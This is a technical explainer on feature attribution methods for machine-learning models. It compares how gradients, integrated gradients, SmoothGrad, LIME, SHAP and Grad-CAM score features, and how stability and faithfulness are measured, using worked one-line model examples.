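# Stability and faithfulness in feature attribution explanations

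## What an attribution claims, and how stability and faithfulness can conflict

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a vector with one score per input feature, which represents how much that feature mattered to the prediction. The features might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email or the entries on a loan application. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

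Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they run on a trained model and play no part in how it reaches its predictions. An attribution is therefore a claim about the model that may be false.

People who rely on attributions usually want them to be faithful, meaning that they describe what the model computes, and stable, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use a medical case to show why stability matters. Suppose a model classifies a tissue image as malignant and the saliency map highlights one region. A second image looks the same and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different region. Even if both diagnoses are right, a doctor can't rely on the maps to choose a biopsy site. Stability can conflict with faithfulness, however, because a model can behave differently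 at two nearly identical inputs, and an attribution that stays the same for both leaves out some of what the model computes.

### How the main methods arrive at their scores

Write f for the model's output (for a classifier, usually the score of one class) and x for the input.

The simplest attribution is the raw gradient, the derivative of f with respect to each feature at x. A large derivative means a tiny change in the feature would change the output a lot. The gradient takes little compute, but its best-known weakness is that it depends only on how f behaves at x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with a single feature whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature seems not to matter, even though only that feature could have raised the output from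 0 to 1.

Their remedy is integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. It then multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature travelled:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat example, the single feature now gets a score of 1.

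SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over noisy copies of the input x. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x, compute the raw gradient at the noisy copy, repeat this n times and take the mean. On an image classifier of the time, they preferred the maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They had no correct attribution to compare with and judged the maps by eye, so the result doesn't show whether the maps are accurate.

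LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no gradients. It hides random subsets of the words in a text, or of the patches in an image, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble x. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with features as the players. Features are added one at a time in some order, and each is credited with the change in output when it is added. A feature's score is its average credit over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, and proved that within a broad class of additive explanations only one solution has a certain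 set of desirable properties. The number of feature combinations doubles with each additional feature, so for most models practical versions sample them.

Grad-CAM is for convolutional image networks, whose late layers contain coarse grids that record where in the image various patterns occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), explains that the method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The result is stretched to the size of the image and marks regions, but it does not give each pixel's exact contribution.

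These methods compute different quantities, not better and worse estimates of the same one. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because the output rises only when both features are raised from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call it somewhat subjective to prefer either result. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

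The assumption that matters most for stability is which inputs the method uses besides x. The raw gradient uses none. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of x, with the amount of noise set by the user, and integrated gradients uses points on a line that may extend far from x. LIME and the Shapley methods use copies of x with whole words or patches removed, which can be even further away.

### What the two words mean

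Faithfulness is how well an attribution describes what the model computes. Measuring it requires a specific test. One test is to delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the output drops. Another is to use the scores to predict how the output will change under a chosen family of alterations, then count the errors. An attribution may do well on one test and badly on another, so any claim that it is faithful needs to specify the test. Formal versions come later.

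Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would expect, and an implausible attribution can still be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their explanation of one prediction picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation looked wrong because the model was relying on these irrelevant words. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

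The same paper requires local fidelity, meaning that an explanation must match how the model behaves near the input. It does not specify how near, although this can affect whether an explanation counts as faithful. It also acknowledges that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. (Attributions can also change when someone retrains the model, or when a method that draws random samples runs twice on the same input, but those are other kinds of stability.) Unlike faithfulness, stability involves no comparison with the model's behaviour. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the most stable explanation possible is the same vector for every input, which is vacuous. So stability is not desirable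 by itself. The case for it has to be that instability is a sign of something wrong, or that an explanation that changes with slight changes in the input is no use to the person who has to act on it.

### Same label, different map

In a 2017 study, published at a conference in 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed how much the saliency maps of ordinary image classifiers could change. They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the pre-trained network SqueezeNet classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for an altered copy that kept the same predicted label and changed no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The search took 300 small steps, each in a direction that changed the map further.

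The search had three versions with different goals. The first lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, the second moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third shifted the scores towards a region the attacker had chosen in advance. On a picture of a trailer truck, the third moved the highlighted area onto a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

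Random noise alone caused much of the effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted each pixel value up or down by 8, the old and new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. This was true for the raw gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through the network. A viewer would notice somewhat less change than this figure suggests, because the noise scrambled small areas of the map but mostly preserved its overall shape. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The network's confidence in its prediction hardly changed under either the noise or the attacks.

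### A one-line model that does the same

A network with a million weights is a poor place to think about why this happens. The following model has one feature and shows the same behaviour:

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

It is a straight line with a small, fast ripple on top. The ripple never takes the output more than 0.1 away from the line. Its slope is another matter, since the derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + 5 cos(50x)

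and the second term, which comes entirely from the ripple, swings between +5 and −5. At x = 0 the raw gradient is 6. At x = 0.063 (more exactly π/50, where the cosine reaches −1) it is −4. Between those two inputs the output has gone from 0 to 0.063, with a brief rise to about 0.13 on the way.

Suppose x is an applicant's income on some scale and f is a credit score. Two applicants with almost the same income have almost the same score, but the raw gradient indicates that more income would raise the first applicant's score a great deal and lower the second's.

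Both gradients are accurate for very small changes. If the first applicant's x rises by 0.001, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.006, which matches the true gain to three decimal places. If the second applicant's x rises by the same amount, the score falls by 0.004, again as predicted. For larger changes, both gradients are badly wrong. The gradient at x = 0 predicts that a rise of 0.063 will add 0.38 to the score, but it adds only 0.063. If either applicant's x rose by 0.5, the score would rise by about 0.5.

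### Two readings of the flip

One view is that the explanation is at fault. On this view, the model is for practical purposes the line f(x) = x, and a method that returns 6 at one point and −4 at a nearby point describes the ripple instead of the line. Smilkov and colleagues suggest something similar about real networks, that the speckle in a saliency map may reflect "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". They added noise to an image, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along the straight path from the original to the noisy copy. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Smilkov and colleagues add that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly. If this view is right, the gradient averaged over a neighbourhood is a better explanation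 than the gradient at a point.

Another view is that the instability comes from the model. The slope of f is 6 at one input and −4 at the other. An attribution of 1 at both would be stable, but it would hide that a small increase at x = 0.063 lowers the output. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own attacks this way, arguing that the saliency maps correctly measure the network's sensitivity at each of the two images and differ because the network is fragile. Smilkov and colleagues also raise the possibility that scattered pixels are central to how a network produces its output. Yeh and colleagues raise a related concern about making explanations more stable. If the model is sensitive, its explanation perhaps should be too, and reducing that sensitivity could push the explanation towards a constant, uninformative one.

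The two aims can conflict here. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that SmoothGrad's maps are much clearer than the raw gradient's but its local attributions are slightly less precise, because the raw gradient is as local as an attribution can be. Sarpong and Commey think the real tension is between faithfulness to the model at the point x and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood of x, and they do not consider stability and faithfulness strictly opposed. In the example, the exact answer at x = 0 is 6, while the answer over any stretch containing many ripples is close to 1.

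With a real network, it is hard to tell which reading applies. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of them from side effects of altering the data. The one-line model avoids this problem because its formula is known. Even then, people who agree on every value of f and f′ can disagree about whether 6 and −4 are good explanations.

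## How stability is measured

To measure stability, an experimenter picks inputs close to x, runs the attribution method on each, and compares the results with the attribution at x. There are many ways to do this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, including stability, in 362 sources, and many differed only in their settings. When measuring stability, changing the settings can affect the result as much as changing the formula.

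### The local Lipschitz estimate

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant L times the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, apply this idea to the attribution method itself and ask how large L has to be near one input. Write Φ(x) for the attribution at x. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

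L(x) = max over y within ε of x of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A high value means that some small step away from x changes the attribution a lot. The estimate covers only a neighbourhood because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs.

The maximum is hard to find because methods such as LIME provide no gradient to guide the search, and each attribution takes time to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They set ε to 0.1 and allowed 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Their values are lower bounds, since a limited search can miss the neighbour that gives the maximum, and the smaller budget probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable by comparison.

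The first tests used artificial two-dimensional data. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Both methods also gave very different explanations for nearly identical inputs to random forests trained on standard tabular datasets. Tiny steps are not meaningful for categorical features, such as those in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, so for these datasets the maximum was taken over other test examples within ε.

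On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared seven methods on a convolutional network. Gaussian noise hardly changed the network's confidence but changed the attributions, especially for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records the effect. When they searched for the nearby input that changed the attributions most, all seven methods did badly, LIME worst of all. For full-size photographs, the search took too much computation to run on more than a few images. For one of these, a picture of a bull mastiff, the alteration moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient maps before and after looked remarkably different.

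Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods like LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient-based ones. Part of this may come from LIME's random sampling, which makes two runs on the same x differ. Unless the experimenter fixes the random seed, the numerator of the ratio doesn't shrink to zero as y approaches x, but the denominator does, and the ratio can become enormous for reasons unrelated to the input. Variation between runs can be large. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of words from repeated runs had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.16 when the explanation methods used 25 to 200 altered copies of each text. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

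No universal value of L counts as stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a reasonable value depends on the purpose of the explanation, and they use the estimate only to compare methods. The measure is still used, for example in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025).

### Max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within radius r:

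max-sensitivity(x, r) = max over y within r of x of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖

They prefer it because the Lipschitz ratio can be unbounded for the gradients of ReLU networks, which are very common. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so a network of these units is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the boundaries.

The simplest case is f(x) = max(0, x), whose gradient is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. At x = 0.001, the nearest point with the other gradient is 0.001 away, so the local Lipschitz estimate is 1/0.001 = 1,000. At x = 0.00001 the estimate is 100,000, and it grows without limit as x approaches 0. Max-sensitivity is 1 at both points, provided the radius extends past 0. Max-sensitivity is finite as long as the attribution scores are bounded.

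The one-line model from the previous section, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), has no such jumps, so both measures are finite. Its raw gradient is 6 at x = 0 and falls as low as −4 within a radius of 0.1, so max-sensitivity is 10. The Lipschitz ratio is largest at a distance of about 0.047, where the gradient has fallen by about 8.4, giving a ratio of about 181. Yeh and colleagues give a general inequality that max-sensitivity is at most r times the local Lipschitz estimate. Here that bound is 0.1 × 181 = 18.1, which is consistent with the max-sensitivity of 10.

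The next table shows both measures and the average change over all neighbours within the radius, at x = 0 and at x = π/100 (about 0.031), which is halfway down the same ripple.

| Input | Radius | Max-sensitivity | Average change | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.0 | 181 |
| 0.031 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.3 | 250 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 61 |
| 0.031 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 250 |

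A stability score is hard to interpret without its radius, because the radius can change which explanation is rated more stable. With a radius of 0.1, the explanation at x = 0 is less stable than the one at x = 0.031 by max-sensitivity but more stable by the Lipschitz estimate. With a radius of 0.01, it is more stable by both measures, because the gradient peaks at x = 0 and so changes slowly very close to it, while at x = 0.031 it changes at its maximum rate.

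Yeh and colleagues also favor max-sensitivity because random sampling can estimate it. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, estimates it by adding uniform noise to the input and taking the largest resulting change in the explanation across the samples. But random samples can easily miss the worst case when there are thousands of features. Ghorbani and colleagues found that deliberate attacks changed saliency maps far more than random noise did, so a sampled maximum may be much too low.

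The choice between the two measures isn't settled. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) used two tests to check robustness measures, including max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. Only the local Lipschitz estimate passed both.

### Allowing for changes in the model's behaviour

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that comparing explanations with inputs alone assumes the model behaves the same way at the original and altered inputs. If it doesn't, they argue, a faithful explanation should change too. They illustrate this with a small network trained on points arranged in circles. Slightly altered points kept their predicted class, but for some of them the network's internal activations were far from the original point's and close to those of the other class.

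Their relative measures start from the percentage change in the attribution, calculated feature by feature, and divide it by a change in something else. For relative input stability this is the percentage change in the input:

relative input stability = max over y of ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(y)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − y) / x‖

Relative representation stability instead divides by the percentage change in the network's internal activations. Relative output stability divides by the change in the network's logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. All three measures use only neighbours with the same predicted class, and a small positive floor keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

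The denominator determines which changes in the explanation count as instability. Dividing by the input change accounts only for how far the input moved. Dividing by the change in activations also accounts for a network that reaches the same label in a different way, since a large internal change then offsets a large change in the explanation. This requires access to the network's internals. Dividing by the change in logits doesn't, but it fails to account for internal changes that leave the logits unchanged.

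The ripple in the one-line model is a case of this last kind. At x = 0.082 the output is 0, as it is at x = 0, but the gradient has gone from 6 to about −1.9. Relative output stability divides that change by a number close to zero, so the score is huge and depends mainly on the chosen floor. The measure therefore doesn't support the view that the gradient should follow the ripple, even though it is meant to take the model's behaviour into account.

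Percentages allow comparisons between methods whose scores are on different scales. Max-sensitivity doesn't, because multiplying every attribution by 100 also multiplies max-sensitivity by 100. But percentages can be misleading or undefined near zero. A score that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 has risen by 900%, although both values may be negligible, and relative input stability is undefined at x = 0 because it divides by x. Percentages also depend on the starting value. The gradients 6 and −4 differ by 167% if 6 is the starting value and by 250% if −4 is.

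Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a random control on data about credit risk, bail and income. For each dataset they took 100 test cases and 50 noisy copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, with an average advantage of 12.7%. This result partly reflects the set-up, since they set SmoothGrad's averaging noise to 0.05, the same as the noise in the test.

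They also proved that relative input stability is at most relative representation stability times a factor that grows with how strongly the network's first layer amplifies input changes. They call this bound tight, although it was on average 233% higher than the values they measured.

### Comparing rankings instead of scores

Many users look only at which features rank highest, so a change in the scores matters to them if it changes the order. Suppose three features have scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. If the first two scores swap, the attribution moves by a Euclidean distance of only 0.014, but a different feature is now the most important. If all three scores double, the attribution moves by 0.70 and the order stays the same.

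*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022; later retitled *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*) shows that this happens with real attributions. It compares two altered saliency maps of one image. The map closer to the original in distance shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant map shared 92%.

The usual measure of this is top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common. Chen and colleagues propose another measure, ranking thickness. They draw random neighbours of x and follow the straight line from x to each one. For a pair of features, thickness is the fraction of the line, averaged over the neighbours, where the feature that ranks higher at x still ranks at least as high as the other. A value of 1 means the order never flips. For the top k, they average thickness over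 every pair with one feature inside the top k and one outside it, so swaps within the top k don't count.

A fraction of this kind is hard to optimise, so they replace it with the average gap between the two scores and train models to make that gap large. The average gap again depends on scale, because doubling every score doubles it. It can also stay high when the two scores swap order on part of the line, if the lead is large enough along most of it.

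Rankings omit the size of each attribution, and rankings by absolute value also omit its sign, however many features the model has. In the one-line model, the only feature always ranks first, so top-1 overlap is 100% for every pair of applicants, including the two whose gradients are 6 and −4. A loan applicant needs the sign to know whether more income would help.

Measuring stability by scores or by rankings can change which method looks most stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers. SHAP was the most stable by the local Lipschitz measure, but LPI was by measures based on the top five features.

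### Which neighbours count

A single neighbouring input with a very different explanation can affect worst-case measures such as max-sensitivity, even if such inputs are rare. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses both the average and the maximum, because one large deviation can matter in a high-stakes setting even if the average looks acceptable. An average is more suitable for ordinary measurement noise. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) converts the average change under Gaussian noise into a bounded score. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, take a probabilistic approach and prove minimum levels of stability for SHAP and other methods when the model is likely to be smooth near an input.

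Many studies discard neighbours that the model puts in a different class, on the grounds that a different decision should have a different explanation. Discarding neighbours can only lower a maximum taken over the neighbours, and the effect is greatest near a decision boundary. For an applicant who narrowly qualified for a loan, the test would ignore all the similar applicants who were refused, and those may be the comparisons the applicant cares about.

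Neighbours can also be unrealistic. Adding independent noise to each feature of a loan application may produce a 20-year-old with 15 years of employment. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) deals with this by drawing noise that follows the correlations in the training data.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, tested how much the realism of the neighbours matters, using neural networks trained on eight tabular datasets. Their stability score is the average Spearman correlation between the feature ranking at x and the rankings at about 100 neighbours with the same predicted class. One method of generating neighbours added random noise to the numerical features and occasionally switched a category. The other grouped the real data into small clusters, picked a cluster near x and moved x a short way towards its medoid, the most central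 real example in it. They explained each prediction with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layerwise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the network) and an ensemble that merges the three rankings.

The medoid-based neighbours gave higher stability scores than the noisy ones, both for the individual methods and for the ensemble. This doesn't show that they measure stability better, because Vascotto and colleagues had required realistic neighbours to score higher. They also tuned both kinds so that at least 95% of neighbours kept their predicted class, but did not match them for distance from x, so some of the difference may arise because the medoid-based neighbours were closer.

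The researchers had no correct stability score to compare against, so they used an indirect check. They trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset, assuming that the networks would agree on inputs with stable explanations. They then measured how well the stability score separated inputs on which the networks agreed from those on which they disagreed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the ensemble, the medoid-based neighbours did better than the noisy neighbours on five of the seven datasets where the check was possible. On the census income data, the noisy neighbours did better, at 0.83 against 0.70. On several datasets neither kind was much better than chance, so the score is only weakly related to the networks' agreement.

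A fixed threshold for robustness is hard to justify. Vascotto and colleagues suggest 0.80 as a default, but none of the 400 test cases in a mushroom dataset counted as robust, even though all three networks classified the dataset perfectly. They attribute this to using the same threshold for every dataset.

### A constant explanation gets a perfect score

If an attribution method returns the same vector for every input, its max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate are both zero. The relative measures are also zero, provided no score in the vector is zero. If no two scores in the vector are equal, the ranking is the same for every input and the Spearman correlation is 1.

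In the one-line model, an attribution of 1 everywhere, which is a fair summary of the overall trend, gets a perfect score, but so does a nonsensical attribution of −1,000 everywhere. The random control in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison could not reveal this flaw. A constant control would have beaten SmoothGrad on all three of their measures.

Stability alone is therefore not enough to rank attribution methods, because the least stable methods are sometimes the most accurate. In the comparison on logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose workings could be inspected, LIME was the least stable of the three methods but gave the most accurate explanations. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues tested seven methods on ImageNet, and one of their own had both the highest max-sensitivity (1.33) and the lowest error on their faithfulness test. They had designed it to minimise that error, so that was expected,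 but the result shows that low error doesn't require low sensitivity.

### Other properties called stability

Some papers use "stability" to mean something else. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), for example, uses it to mean that an explanation stays much the same after a small change in the model's training data.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) hold the training data and the attribution fixed and test whether the prediction is stable. They keep the top 25% of features, blank out the rest, and check whether restoring a few more changes the prediction. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the selected patches of a photograph, but restoring three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef". An explanation is hard stable at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction.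 Soft stability is the proportion of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. About 150 random samples are enough to estimate this proportion to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

A constant explanation has no automatic advantage on this test, because the test shows the selected features to the model. On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than the gradient-based methods, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found methods like LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based ones under small changes to the input.

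## How faithfulness is measured

To measure faithfulness, an experimenter changes the input and checks whether the model's output changes as the attribution implies. Tests differ in what is changed, by how much, and what counts as a match. These choices can determine which of two attributions scores as more faithful.

### Infidelity

The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues treats an attribution Φ as a set of predictions about the model's output and computes their mean squared error:

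INFD = E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a perturbation, a vector with one entry per feature, which the experimenter subtracts from the input x. The actual fall in the output is f(x) − f(x − I). The predicted fall is IᵀΦ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score. E is the average over random draws of I from a distribution that the experimenter picks.

Suppose two features have scores of 2 and −1, and the perturbation lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. The predicted fall in the output is 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. If the output falls by 1.2, this perturbation contributes a squared error of (1.2 − 0.9)² = 0.09 to the average.

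The formula does not specify the distribution of I. I could be tiny noise, the whole difference between x and a blank baseline, or that difference for a random subset of the features. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information, because it can be inferred from the surrounding pixels. One of their versions therefore removes whole squares of pixels.

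### The attribution that minimises infidelity

Finding the Φ with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares problem, like fitting a regression with no intercept. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ to zero gives

Φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

The right-hand factor measures how strongly the output changes along with each feature. The inverse matrix corrects for features that tend to change together. Yeh and colleagues write the same solution as a weighted average of integrated gradients along the lines from x − I to x.

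The inverse exists only if the perturbations vary in every direction. It doesn't exist for a single fixed perturbation from x to a baseline x′. In that case, any attribution gets a perfect score if its scores satisfy completeness once they are multiplied by the changes in the features. This includes integrated gradients, but also an attribution that assigns the whole difference in output to one arbitrary feature.

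With other distributions, the optimum is a familiar method:

- If I changes one randomly chosen feature by ε, the optimum approaches the raw gradient as ε shrinks to zero.
- If I sets one randomly chosen feature to zero, the optimum is occlusion. Each feature's score, multiplied by its value, is the fall in output when that feature alone goes to zero.
- If I sets a random group of features to zero, and each group of k out of d features has a probability proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d,k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d,k) is the number of such groups, the optimum (again multiplied by the input) is the Shapley value. The weight is infinite when k = d, which forces the scores to add up to the total change exactly.

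These optima differ for the earlier example model, which outputs the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3), the raw gradient multiplied by the input is (1, 0), occlusion gives (1, 1) and the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5). The table shows the fall in output that each method predicts.

| Change to the input | Actual fall | Raw gradient | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature from 1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
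| Second feature from 3 to 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| First feature to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second feature to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both features to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No attribution could get all of the last three rows right, because each of the two scores would have to be 1 and their sum would have to be 1 as well. Because an attribution is additive and the model isn't, an attribution that exactly matches the model on some of these changes must be wrong on others.

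### Step size in the one-line model

In the model f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), the raw gradient at x = 0 is 6, while the slope of the overall trend is 1. If the perturbation lowers x from 0 by a fixed step δ, the output falls by δ + 0.1 sin(50δ). The gradient predicts a fall of 6δ, and the trend predicts δ.

For very small steps, the gradient has almost no error, while the slope 1 is off by about 5δ, a squared error of about 25δ². For larger steps, the slope 1 has the smaller error.

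| Step δ | Actual fall | Squared error of 6 | Squared error of 1 | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0060 | 0.000000000004 | 0.000025 | 6.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.000004 | 0.0023 | 5.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.36 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 25.3 | 0.0007 | 0.97 |

The scores 1 and 6 are equally faithful at a step of about 0.038, and 1 is more faithful at every larger step. Neither is always close to the best score. For example, at a step of 0.1 the ripple cancels almost all of the trend, and the best score is 0.04.

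Infidelity leaves open whether 6 or 1 is the right explanation, but it turns the dispute into a question about how large a change the explanation is meant to cover. That question is easier to argue about because it depends on what the user plans to do. Mixing small and large steps usually favors the explanation that fits the large ones, because squared errors tend to grow with the step. If half the draws are 0.001 and half are 1, the gradient's infidelity is about 12.6 and the slope's is about 0.0004, even though the gradient predicts better in half of the draws.

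Published infidelity scores also depend on whether the attributions were rescaled first. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by the constant that minimized its infidelity before scoring it. This allows fair comparisons between methods with different units, but it means that only the relative sizes of the attribution scores are tested. In the one-line model, rescaling would turn 6, 1 and even −4 into the same number.

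Yeh and colleagues also tested whether attributions with low infidelity help people see what a model relies on. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw attributions from four methods and had to work out which half the model was using. They were right 47% of the time with the raw gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the attribution that minimised infidelity. Infidelity fell in the same order, from 0.55 to 0.38, 0.35 and 0.00.

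Each method in this experiment received 32 answers, so the first three results are 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, about what guessing would produce. The fourth method minimised infidelity for perturbations that removed one half of the picture or the other, which is the distinction people were asked to make. The experiment shows that an attribution built to answer a particular question can help people answer it, but it is not much evidence about infidelity under other perturbations.

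### Distance from the raw gradient

Another criterion treats the raw gradient as the truth and measures how far an attribution is from it:

‖Φ(x) − ∇f(x)‖

This is closely related to infidelity. For a very small perturbation I, the output falls by about Iᵀ∇f(x), so the prediction error is about Iᵀ(Φ − ∇f(x)). If the entries of I are independent, with mean zero and variance ε², infidelity is approximately ε² times the squared distance between Φ and the gradient. In the one-line model at x = 0, the slope 1 differs from the gradient by 5, which gives the 25 in 25δ².

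By this criterion the raw gradient is perfect for every model at every input, just as a constant attribution is perfect on a stability test. Any averaging counts as a loss by definition, unless the average equals the gradient. Some studies of smoothing use this criterion. They can measure how far smoothing moves an attribution, but they can't show that smoothing made it more faithful. The criterion suits questions about extremely small changes. For a change of 0.5 in an applicant's income, it favours an attribution of 6 over one of 1, even though 6 is the worse guide.

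### Removing the top features

Deletion tests use only the ranking of the features. The experimenter removes features from the input, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each removal. If the top features matter to the model, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the deletion curve is good. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, and a large area under the insertion curve is good.

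For text, the usual measures are comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls when the top-ranked words are deleted, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those words remain. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats comprehensiveness as a check for unimportant features that the explanation includes, and sufficiency as a check for important features that it leaves out. The two can conflict. Suppose a review contains "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for the model to classify it as negative. An explanation that picks out only "awful" has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because "dreadful" keeps the prediction in place.

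Like the ranking measures of stability, deletion tests can't distinguish between 6, 1 and −4 in the one-line model. Subhash and colleagues stress that the value used to replace a removed feature significantly affects the test's result. Black, grey and blurred pixels can give different curves for the same attribution.

Replacement also creates unusual inputs. A photograph with grey patches may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output might fall because the picture is unusual and not because the missing pixels mattered. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It masks the top-scoring features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked data and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking the same number of features at random. Because the new model is trained on masked images, they are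 no longer unlike its training data.

Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, although it requires retraining the model for every point on its curve. A more serious objection is that the retrained model differs from the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first, removing the first may not reduce the new model's accuracy, because it can learn to use the second. An attribution that correctly identified the first feature as important to the original model would then score poorly.

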